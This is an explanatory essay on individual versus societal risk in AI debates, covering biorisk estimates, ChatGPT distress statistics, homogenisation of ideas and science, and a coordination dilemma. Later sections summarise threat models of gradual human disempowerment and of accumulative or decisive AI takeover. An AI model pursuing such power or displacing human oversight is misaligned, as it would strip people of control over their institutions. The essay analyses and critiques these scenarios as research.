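# Individual and Societal Risk Framing in Arguments About AI Dangers

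## What separates a risk to a person from a risk to a society?

Individual risk is the chance that one person comes to harm in a stated period, such as 1 in a million per year. Societal risk describes a danger by its effect on a whole population or its institutions. Safety engineers have used both measures since the 1970s for chemical plants, dams and nuclear reactors. People arguing about artificial intelligence now use them too, mostly without naming them. Two people who accept the same estimate of harm can disagree because one of them has divided it by the population to get the risk per person.

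In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) examined the risk that AI could help lone attackers or very small groups start an epidemic. Righetti estimated the present chance that such an attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year. If future AI systems crossed two thresholds, one for coaching science graduates through the laboratory work and one for helping with the plan of attack, and no new safeguards were added, the chance would rise to 1.0% a year and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

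For society, this is a 1-in-100 chance, every year, of a deliberate epidemic, but the danger to any one person is tiny. Dividing 14,000 deaths by the world's roughly 8.2 billion people gives each person a risk of less than 2 in a million a year. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 in a million, a risk few people worry about.

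The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work had a median of 8,000. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters about an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters' median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result of a laboratory trial, in which novices with mid-2025 models did no better than novices with only the internet. That trial is already dated, since 2026 models give more accurate advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and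 Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026. But using a different estimate scales both descriptions up or down together, so the contrast between them remains.

### The basic measures

The US National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* (1989) uses "hazard" to mean anything with the potential to do harm, while "risk" also takes into account the probability of that harm. Two coasts exposed to the same severe hurricane face the same hazard, but if it strikes one coast once in 200 years and the other once in 20, the first has a tenth of the risk.

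An engineer calculates an individual risk by multiplying the chance of an accident by the chance that it would kill a given person. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of the Dutch university's online textbook, assumes that a flood kills one in ten of the people behind a dike. If the dike fails once in 10,000 years on average, each resident's risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 100,000 a year. The calculation has to be about the people exposed to the hazard. HSE remarks that a national average for death by hang-gliding would be meaningless, since only the risk to people who hang-glide matters.

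Small risks of death can be measured in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, credit Ronald Howard with suggesting the unit in the 1970s. Running a marathon carries a risk of seven micromorts, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. In Righetti's AI scenario, each person alive faces fewer than two micromorts a year.

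Expected deaths are the average number of deaths per year over the very long run. One can calculate them by multiplying the deaths in each possible event by its yearly probability and adding up the results, or by adding up the individual risks of everyone exposed. Both methods always give the same total, whether people die one by one or all together. This causes much of the trouble, because a steady trickle of deaths can have the same average as a rare disaster that kills many people at once.

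Engineers therefore draw an F-N curve, a graph of how often per year an event kills N or more people. N is on the horizontal axis and the frequency F is on the vertical axis, usually both on logarithmic scales because the numbers span many powers of ten. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* gives an example with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and the other kills 100 and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Both kill at least 10 people, so the curve is flat at 0.011, the sum of their chances, up to N = 10. Beyond that only the larger accident counts, so the curve drops to 0.001 and stays flat until it ends at N = 100. On ordinary axes, the area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year, here 0.2, half from each accident.

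### Ten million people at one micromort each

Suppose ten million people each face a yearly death risk of 1 in a million. In case A, the deaths are independent, like falls from ladders. In case B, a single event with a yearly probability of 1 in a million would kill all ten million.

| | A: independent deaths | B: one event kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
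| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly toll | about 3 | about 10,000 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | about 1 in 22,000 | 999,999 in a million |
| Typical toll over ten years | about 100 | 0 |

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a year's death toll typically differs from the average. If n people each face a risk p and the deaths are independent, the variance is np(1 − p), which is almost exactly 10, and the standard deviation is 3.2. If a single event kills everybody, the toll is either 0 or n, so the variance is n²p(1 − p), or about 100 million, and the standard deviation is about 10,000.

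Most real hazards fall between these two cases. If r is the correlation between the deaths of any two people, the variance of the death toll is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r], which gives case A when r is 0 and case B when r is 1. Even a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation to about 316, a hundred times its value for independent deaths.

Accident records are a good guide to the risk of independent deaths. Ten years of records would contain about 100 deaths, enough to estimate the risk to within about 10%. If the danger is instead a single event that kills everyone, there is a 99.999% chance that ten years of records will contain no deaths. They would very probably also contain none if the true chance of the event were 1 in 1,000 a year, which would make expected deaths 10,000 a year instead of 10. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without the event rule out only yearly chances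 above about one in four.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) warns that accident data covering too short a period can leave out representative accidents. HSE's risk assessors do not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, though they allow that finding nothing after a long and thorough search may be some evidence of it. The probability of a hazard like case B therefore has to come from models, analogies and judgement, as Righetti's 1% did. Such an estimate is less reliable than a count of ladder deaths, and it can be too high or too low.

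The two cases have different F-N curves. Each independent death is a separate event, so the curve for case A has a height of 10 events a year at N = 1 and is zero from N = 2 onward. The curve for case B is flat at one-millionth from N = 1 to N = 10 million, then drops to zero. The area under each curve is 10, since 10 × 1 and 0.000001 × 10,000,000 both equal 10. Dividing that area by the population gives the average individual risk, but knowing that this risk is "1 in a million" is not enough to reconstruct the curve.

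### How engineers came to set two limits

After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Netherlands began to set dike heights by the yearly chance that the sea would rise above them, according to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*. For nuclear reactors, F. R. Farmer plotted probability against consequence. His diagram was a forerunner of the F-N curve that the French reference publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes as still valid.

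Chemical accidents pushed regulators to separate the two kinds of risk. Explosions at Flixborough in England in 1974 and at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975 did far more damage than experts had thought possible. HSE commissioned a study of the danger to people living around the plants at Canvey Island, and the Dutch followed with studies of their own. One of these, on liquefied petroleum gas, treated risk as too complex for a single number and gave three: the expected number of deaths, the chance that a person at a particular spot dies, and the chance that a certain number of people die across the whole area. The last two became the basis of Dutch legal criteria in 2004. Britain had earlier arrived at a similar distinction through nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of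 both individual and social risk, and HSE's 1988 document was the response.

TU Delft explains limiting individual risk, as well as total risk, as a matter of fairness, since it stops a regulator from keeping the total low by concentrating the danger on a few people. The National Academies give pesticides as an example. Pesticides have helped to make wholesome food more available and may well have reduced the total danger to society, but the farm workers who handle them are still exposed to the chemicals.

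The societal limit exists for accidents that result in "large numbers of people being killed in one go", a phrase quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*. An individual limit can miss these. A tanker of toxic gas passes many thousands of homes but adds very little risk to each, so every household may be within the individual limit. *International Comparison on the Application of Societal Risk Criteria* identifies transport as an area where some risks only make sense when assessed by societal methods. Some societal limits also include catastrophe aversion, which means treating one event that kills many people as worse than the same number of separate deaths.

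### Aggregate, tail and structural harm

Societal risk takes more than one form, and AI supplies candidates for each.

Aggregate harm is the total of many small or rare harms spread over many people. TU Delft illustrates it with a car that has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a death through a technical failure. A thousand such cars would cause one death a century, while 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year, even though each driver's own risk stays the same. Software can spread faster than cars. Suppose a medical chatbot gives one user in 100,000 a fatally wrong answer each year. A year-long trial with 1,000 patients would almost certainly miss the problem, but with 100 million users the chatbot would cause 1,000 deaths a year.

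Tail risk is the chance of a rare event that harms very many people at once, such as the AI-assisted epidemic. Epidemics are also fat-tailed, meaning that most of their total harm comes from a few very large events. Righetti found that the average toll of an epidemic depended heavily on a small chance of enormous ones, so a forecast that leaves out the extreme cases also leaves out much of the expected harm. Existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is the most extreme kind of tail risk.

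Structural risk is harm that arises from how people, firms and states respond to one another, rather than from a single accident or attacker. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the usual division of AI dangers into accidents and misuse leaves some out, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. If AI became good enough at reading sensor data to find a country's missile submarines, that country might fear losing its means of retaliation and prepare its missiles to launch more quickly. Its rival might then do the same. War by mistake would become more likely, even though every system had worked as intended and nobody had attacked anyone. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) argues more generally that rapid adoption of AI can produce system-wide effects of this kind.

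The measures defined above work poorly for structural risk. An F-N curve requires countable events and deaths, and a slow loss of trust in institutions provides neither. The difficulty predates AI, as HSE's work on major accidents shows. HSE wrote that the full consequences of such an accident would include the emergency response, the abandoned land and the shock to social and political life. But it conceded that there was no agreed way to add these up, so it used the chance that a given number of people die as its measure and left the other effects to be kept in mind.

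### Personal advice and policy argument

A frame is a choice of which true facts about a situation to present, and in what form. "Your risk is under 2 in a million" and "there is a 1-in-100 chance of a deliberate epidemic each year" are two frames for the same estimate by Righetti, and neither is false. The mistake is to take the answer to one question as the answer to another. This is easy to do with figures for individual risk, because people use them both to advise individuals and to argue about what a government should do.

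Individual risk figures are often useful as advice because each person can weigh their own chance of harm against a benefit they want. In examples from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), people keep using the roads even though more than 5,000 die on them each year, and a woman who wants a child does not change her mind on learning that about 1 in 10,000 women die from having one. By that standard, someone who hears about AI and engineered viruses can reasonably decide to change nothing in daily life.

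Policy is different partly because the person who decides is no longer the person at risk. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby and benefits people much further away. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a document for the process industries, calls for moving from personal attitudes to risk towards an aggregated public attitude when one group gains and another may suffer. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a study for HSE of what safety is worth, took the same step by turning to people's preferences "in their role as citizens".

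Scale matters even more. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. At that rate, relieving one person of one micromort is worth £1. Any of the ten million people in the example could sensibly refuse to spend £50 a year on removing their own risk, but a government that could remove the risk for all of them should be willing to pay up to £10 million a year. This figure includes no catastrophe aversion and is the same whether the deaths are independent or happen in a single event. Righetti did the equivalent calculation for the AI scenario and valued the 12,000 additional expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, or around $12 for each person on Earth.

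A government also has options that a person lacks. Being careful at home won't stop a stranger from building a virus, but a state can require safeguards in AI systems or screening by companies that sell DNA. Telling someone that they are unlikely to be harmed can therefore be sound advice but a poor argument against a rule. A person who stops leaving the house after hearing of 14,000 expected deaths a year makes the opposite mistake, by treating a number meant for governments as personal advice.

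Low individual risk is still relevant to policy, and the number of people who share it matters a good deal. If a thousand people each face one micromort a year, the annual total under HSE's valuation is £1,000, and a regulator would have good reason to spend its time on something else.

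## How can AI harm a society when each user loses little or even gains?

In the simplest case, small risks to each user add up, as with the medical chatbot that makes rare fatal errors across 100 million users. The harder cases arise when people's choices affect one another. Each user may then gain from AI while the group ends up worse off than if nobody had used it.

### Many people at small risk

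In papers published in 1981 and 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may do very little for each person who takes part. Seat belts, one of Rose's examples, save many lives, but nearly everyone who wears one would have got through the year unhurt without it.

The paradox arises when most cases of a disease come from people at low risk. Babies of older mothers are much more likely to have Down's syndrome, yet in the figures Rose used, most affected babies had mothers under 35.

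| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Risk per birth, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1 in 770 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 1 in 270 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 1 in 76 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 1 in 29 |

Mothers aged 45 or over had about fifty times the risk of mothers under 30. But so few women of that age had babies that they accounted for only 2% of cases, while mothers under 30 accounted for half. A screening programme for mothers aged 40 and over would have missed 87% of cases.

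Rose called finding and protecting the people in most danger the high-risk strategy. The population strategy instead lowers everyone's risk a little. Rose calculated that lowering blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury across a whole population would prevent about 30% of the deaths that blood pressure causes. The philosopher John writes in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that this reasoning offers a sophisticated defence of some controversial policies, such as a minimum price for alcohol and the routine prescription of statins.

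Small side effects also add up across many people. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though it caused fatal complications in only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. When the benefit to each person is tiny, a tiny harm can cancel it, and Rose warned that harms this small may be impossible to detect. The same problem applies to safeguards proposed for every user of an AI system.

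### ChatGPT and mental health

Rose's arithmetic applies naturally to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users. Multiplying each share by the number of weekly users gives the last column.

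| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI accurately described such conversations as extremely rare, at about 1 user in 670 for suicidal planning. The news headline about more than a million people a week was also correct. The three rows can't be added to get a total number of people, because one person can show more than one of these signs.

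The estimates are uncertain. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and that detecting a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms. When a condition is rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. If software wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, it would flag 400,000 people among 800 million even if none had symptoms. Missed cases lower the estimate.

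Weekly figures also don't determine the yearly total. It could range from about 1.2 million people, if the same people talked about suicide every week, to about 62 million, if different people did so each week.

More importantly, none of these numbers measures harm done by ChatGPT. Some people become suicidal whether or not they use a chatbot, and some may open one because they are already in crisis. Measuring the harm would require knowing how often the same people would have reached that state without ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave no rate for comparable non-users. The published figure would be 0.15% whether ChatGPT had raised the weekly share from 0.14%, putting 80,000 more people in danger each week, or lowered it from 0.16%, keeping 80,000 people out of danger.

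These possibilities are hard to tell apart. A trial that randomly assigned people to have access to ChatGPT or not would need about 2.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.14% to 0.15%. Detecting an effect also gets harder as more people use chatbots. Rose noted that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would no longer distinguish the two groups.

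The multiplication does show how many vulnerable people receive ChatGPT's replies, and therefore how much a small change in those replies could matter. OpenAI combined both of Rose's strategies in its response. It changed the default model for everyone and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and it also sent sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for its predecessor. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a reliable weekly count of bad conversations, because OpenAI chose test conversations in which the model was likely to fail. The failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but this test does not measure it.

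### Better stories that resemble each other

So far, the total harm has been the sum of the harms to individuals, and any harm to one person would have been the same if no one else had used AI. In other cases, one person's use of AI changes the value of another person's use, so adding up the individual effects gives the wrong total.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some people could get ideas from a language model while writing short stories and others worked alone. Evaluators judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the improvement was largest for the less creative writers. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which each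 person does better by doing something that leaves the group worse off.

If a model offers a hundred writers with mediocre plots the same good plot, new to each of them, and they all take it, every story improves but a hundred plots become one. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) gives essentially this explanation and suggests a remedy. It reports that creating ten AI personas with different creative outlooks, to vary the ideas offered, kept the benefits of working with AI while preserving variety.

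Another experiment suggests that the loss of variety may not be permanent. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, of AI systems, and of both over repeated rounds of story writing. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but grew steadily more uniform. The mixed networks began with about as much variety as the human ones, but gained the most and finished with the most varied stories. Doshi and Hauser's experiment could not have detected this change because it had only one round of writing.

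Both experiments used models that are now old, so the sizes of the effects may have changed. But a better model wouldn't necessarily help with variety, because more writers will take its suggestions if they are better.

### Scientists' careers and the breadth of science

Science offers a much larger test, involving real careers. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature accepted for publication, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. It identified about 311,000 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

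Using AI appeared to help individual scientists' careers. Researchers who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading their own projects 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the effect on science as a whole, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then measured the width of the region that samples of papers covered. The region was 4.63% narrower for AI papers than for other papers, and it was narrower in all six fields. Later papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than those that cited the same non-AI paper.

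The likely cause is that AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists who use them choose topics where plenty is available. Hao and colleagues found that AI adoption in a topic was closely related to the availability of data, but almost unrelated to the topic's prior impact or funding priority. They compare the result to searching under a lamp post. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce, may get less attention.

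This evidence suggests a conflict between personal and collective interests, but it has two weaknesses. First, ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to take up AI. The advantages persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Second, the 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and does not mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% less ground. Adding similar papers to an existing literature narrows science only if they displace research that scientists would otherwise have done on other topics. AI papers were just 0.75% of the total over the period, which left limited room for displacement, but there will be much more room as AI spreads to most research.

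*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on short-term and long-term citations, and that the results depended heavily on how researchers used the technology. This finding and the previous one can both be true, though they seem to point in opposite directions, because a paper can differ from everything before it and still resemble others published the same year. Hao and colleagues note that overlapping work can also help scientists replicate results and reach solid practical answers sooner.

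### A dilemma with ten firms

In the examples so far, the individual gains are clear but the collective loss is disputed. A small invented case shows how decisions that are each sensible can lead to a loss that is certain and falls on everybody.

Ten firms audit company accounts, and each makes a profit of 100 a year. A firm that lets AI do most of the checking saves 10 a year in wages. But the AI occasionally makes mistakes, and clients who hear about them start to trust all audits a little less. Each of the ten firms loses 2 a year in business for every firm that adopts AI.

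| Firms using AI | Profit of a firm that uses AI | Profit of a firm that does not | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 108 | 98 | 990 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 950 |
| 9 | 92 | 82 | 910 |
| 10 | 90 | – | 900 |

Whatever the others do, a firm gains 8 by adopting AI, because it saves 10 and bears only 2 of the damage its adoption causes. So all ten adopt it, and each ends up with a profit of 90 instead of 100. If only one firm went back to human auditors, its profit would fall from 90 to 82, so each of the ten would correctly say that giving up AI would not raise its profit.

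Inspecting the firms one at a time would not reveal the problem either. Each adoption raises one firm's profit and lowers every other firm's by 2, or around 2%. Together the nine rivals lose 18, more than twice what the adopting firm gains.

Whether AI leaves the firms worse off depends on three numbers: what a firm saves by adopting it (g), what each firm's adoption costs every firm, including itself (c), and the number of firms (n). Each firm gains by adopting when g is greater than c, but universal adoption leaves them all worse off when g is less than n times c. With g at 10 and c at 2, the trap exists only if there are more than five firms. With four firms, universal adoption would leave each with 102 instead of 100, so a rule against AI would make them all poorer. If firms learned from each other's experience with AI, c could be negative, and then too few firms would adopt it.

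Competition alone doesn't prove that AI has trapped an industry or a country in a harmful race. Anyone who claims this has to show that the spillover is harmful and large enough. If it is, the remedy has to apply to all the firms at once. One option is to charge each adopter 18 a year, the damage it does to the others. A firm would then use AI only if it saved more than 20, in which case the group would gain too.

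### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe of GovAI, who made the earlier argument about missile submarines, offer a test for when to think about risk structurally. They ask how much safer everyone would be if the person or firm closest to the harm had behaved better. In many situations, the answer is hardly at all. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. In the audit example, one firm's restraint would raise total profit only from 900 to 910.

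Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to choose between mobilising their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. Such disputes are typical of structural explanations, because nobody can test what would have happened without the railways.

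Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later learned that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project. Better engineering might have helped, but weaker incentives to take the risk would have helped too.

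The same pressures are harder to relieve between countries because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. An adversary could reason the same way. Still, states have sometimes acted together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite, among other cases, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.

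### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious version of the structural argument concerns humanity's control over its own institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have always needed people to do the work, a reason they think is overlooked. Wages have made up around 60% of US national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies serve ordinary people largely because they have money to spend, which they have largely because companies need their labour.

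Suppose that AI can do most of that work better and more cheaply. A firm that insists on human staff and close human oversight loses business to firms that do not, as in the audit example. Income then flows to the owners of AI instead of to workers. The government collects more of its taxes from AI companies, so it has less reason to keep its citizens educated, productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off sources of income such as oil and tend to respond less to their citizens. A government that relies on AI for security also no longer has to worry that police officers and soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

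Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one only moves the problem to the healthy one. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens who live on state payments would depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone or seek power.

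In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, with efficient public services and less crime, but have little say over where society is heading. This is the clearest case of a danger that individual risk fails to capture, because a worker surveyed about her own job and income might report that everything was going well. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

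The argument is a chain of plausible steps, not a measurement, and its early steps have more support than its later ones. Firms certainly copy competitors who cut their costs. It is much more speculative that a democracy would let its citizens lose their influence over many years while still holding elections. Wages' share of income also stayed steady through a century of mechanisation, which is a reason not to assume that it will now collapse. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones, whereas AI may take over the complex ones as well.

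### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way moderate harms can add up. In an "accumulative" risk, they gradually wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a "decisive" risk, the usual scenario in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over.

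When systems back each other up, the risk that all of them fail can grow much faster than the risk that each one fails. Imagine that a country can get through a crisis as long as at least one of three things keeps working: its power grid, its banks or public trust in its government. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 out of 1,000 crises. Now suppose AI-related problems raise each chance to 20%. Someone assessing each one separately would find that its risk had doubled, but the chance of losing all three would be eight times higher, at 8 in 1,000. If the three had also become so dependent on each other that they always failed together, the chance would be 1 in 5.

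Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have degraded public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. Researchers usually classify most of the problems in this story as AI ethics and discuss them separately from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that this separation makes little sense if such problems can lead to an existential catastrophe.

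Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local problem can become a global one. This supports the claim that a collapse could spread everywhere. But a collapse must also be permanent to count as existential, and the argument gives less support for that, since most economies recovered from the pandemic.

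### Must every harm be a harm to somebody?

A sceptic might object to the idea that a society can be harmed, because only people feel pain or go hungry. On this view, AI has done harm only if it has made individuals worse off, and we should be able to identify them and add up their losses.

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) distinguishes harm to an individual, harm to a group, which is the sum of its members' harms, and harm to society, which goes beyond that sum. When police use a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour, each person it misidentifies suffers an individual harm, and together they suffer a collective one. Smuha argues that the system also damages an interest that all citizens share, whatever their colour, in living in a society that treats people equally. Similarly, people who will never go to court have an interest in honest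 courts.

The sceptic can accept nearly all of this, because the citizens who benefit from honest courts are people too, but can't conclude that checking on individuals one at a time is enough. We can ask whether an AI user would be better off if they alone stopped using it, and whether they would be better off if everyone stopped. An audit firm would not be better off if it alone stopped, but would be if everyone did. Both questions are about harm to particular parties, but an individual risk assessment normally covers only the first. So someone can believe that all harm is ultimately harm to persons and still need a societal description to find it.

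The objection is useful in other cases, such as when asking who is worse off because AI-assisted stories resemble each other. Somebody who reads two stories a year may only notice that they are better. The loss falls on people who read widely, and perhaps on later writers, who have fewer kinds of stories to learn from, but how large it is remains open to question. Relative disempowerment raises a deeper disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, because somebody who values comfort much more than political influence may not see disempowerment as a loss at all.

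Harm spread across a society is hard to challenge in court because courts usually require a person who can show that they have been harmed. Smuha gives three reasons why no such person may come forward. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them. If they do, the harm may be too small to justify the cost of going to court. Or they may have consented in exchange for something they wanted, even though the consequences also fall on others who never agreed. Pollution raised similar difficulties, and Smuha proposes borrowing environmental law's solutions, including public impact assessments and a right to challenge official decisions without proving personal injury. Laws that count only single incidents miss cumulative effects. According to Lund's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, EU rules on AI also leave out the cumulative effects of systems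 that are each lawful.

### Can structural claims be wrong?

The other common objection is that claims of this kind are too vague to test, because their proponents can treat a shrinking economy as confirmation and still say that a booming one hides the danger. Kulveit and colleagues invite this objection by writing that prosperity could mask a loss of influence. Kasirzadeh considers the related complaint that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, and answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. That is a reasonable research plan, but the complexity of a model doesn't show that it is correct.

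Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops this criticism from sociology, arguing that both accounts contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better. People in these scenarios watch their own decline without forming movements, changing their habits or voting for somebody else, which is not how societies have usually responded to disruptive technology. Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke a serious conflict long before the technology arrives. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that economic, political and cultural pressures would weaken the attempt. However, they don't estimate how often resistance would fail.

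Breaking such claims into steps can make them testable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this for gradual loss of control. In its account, more capable AI leads to widespread use, widespread use pushes people out of viable jobs, and people without jobs can no longer afford what they need to survive. Each step could be wrong independently of the others. The second would be wrong if AI use became almost universal and employment did not fall. The third would be wrong if employment fell but governments kept everyone fed.

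Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the share of national income that goes to AI rather than to labour or other capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Smuha points to existing indices that break the abstract idea of the rule of law into concrete elements and score countries on each.

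These proposals lack thresholds. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence would be badly compromised. Until someone specifies numbers and dates, a wage share that stayed near 60% for another ten years would count against the theory without refuting it. A sharper test would be a country that came to rely mainly on taxes from AI companies. If its governments still lost elections and changed course when voters objected, that would cast serious doubt on the comparison with rentier states.

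## Were people right to say that bathtubs kill more than terrorists?

Bathtubs have killed more Americans than terrorists have in most periods. In 2011, 431 people drowned in bathtubs in the United States, while Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year there after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (Mueller and Stewart, 2018) gives both figures and defends the comparison. The count is much weaker as an argument about policy, because bathtubs kill people one at a time at a steady rate, while terrorists occasionally kill thousands at once.

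Politicians and journalists have used such comparisons for years. In 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, compared the risk of dying from terrorism to the risk of dying from lightning and told people to "get a life". In 2015 President Obama told the BBC that since 9/11 terrorism had killed fewer than 100 Americans, while guns had killed tens of thousands. Zenko (2015), in *Obama’s Terrorism Mistake*, corrected the terrorism figure to 367, most of them people living or working in Iraq or Afghanistan. Obama often reminded his staff that falls in bathtubs killed more Americans than terrorists did, according to a magazine report quoted in the Cato Institute's *Why Obama Won’t Tell Truth about Terrorism*.

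Two years later the Royal Statistical Society gave an award to a similar comparison, that lawnmowers killed an average of 69 Americans a year and immigrant jihadist terrorists killed two. Kim Kardashian had tweeted it in response to a proposed ban on migrants. Fenton and Neil (2018) objected in *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?* that the count left out the roughly 3,000 deaths on 9/11.

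### The choice of years

Mueller and Stewart's own figures show that the answer depends heavily on the period. The last column compares each yearly average with the 431 bathtub drownings in 2011.

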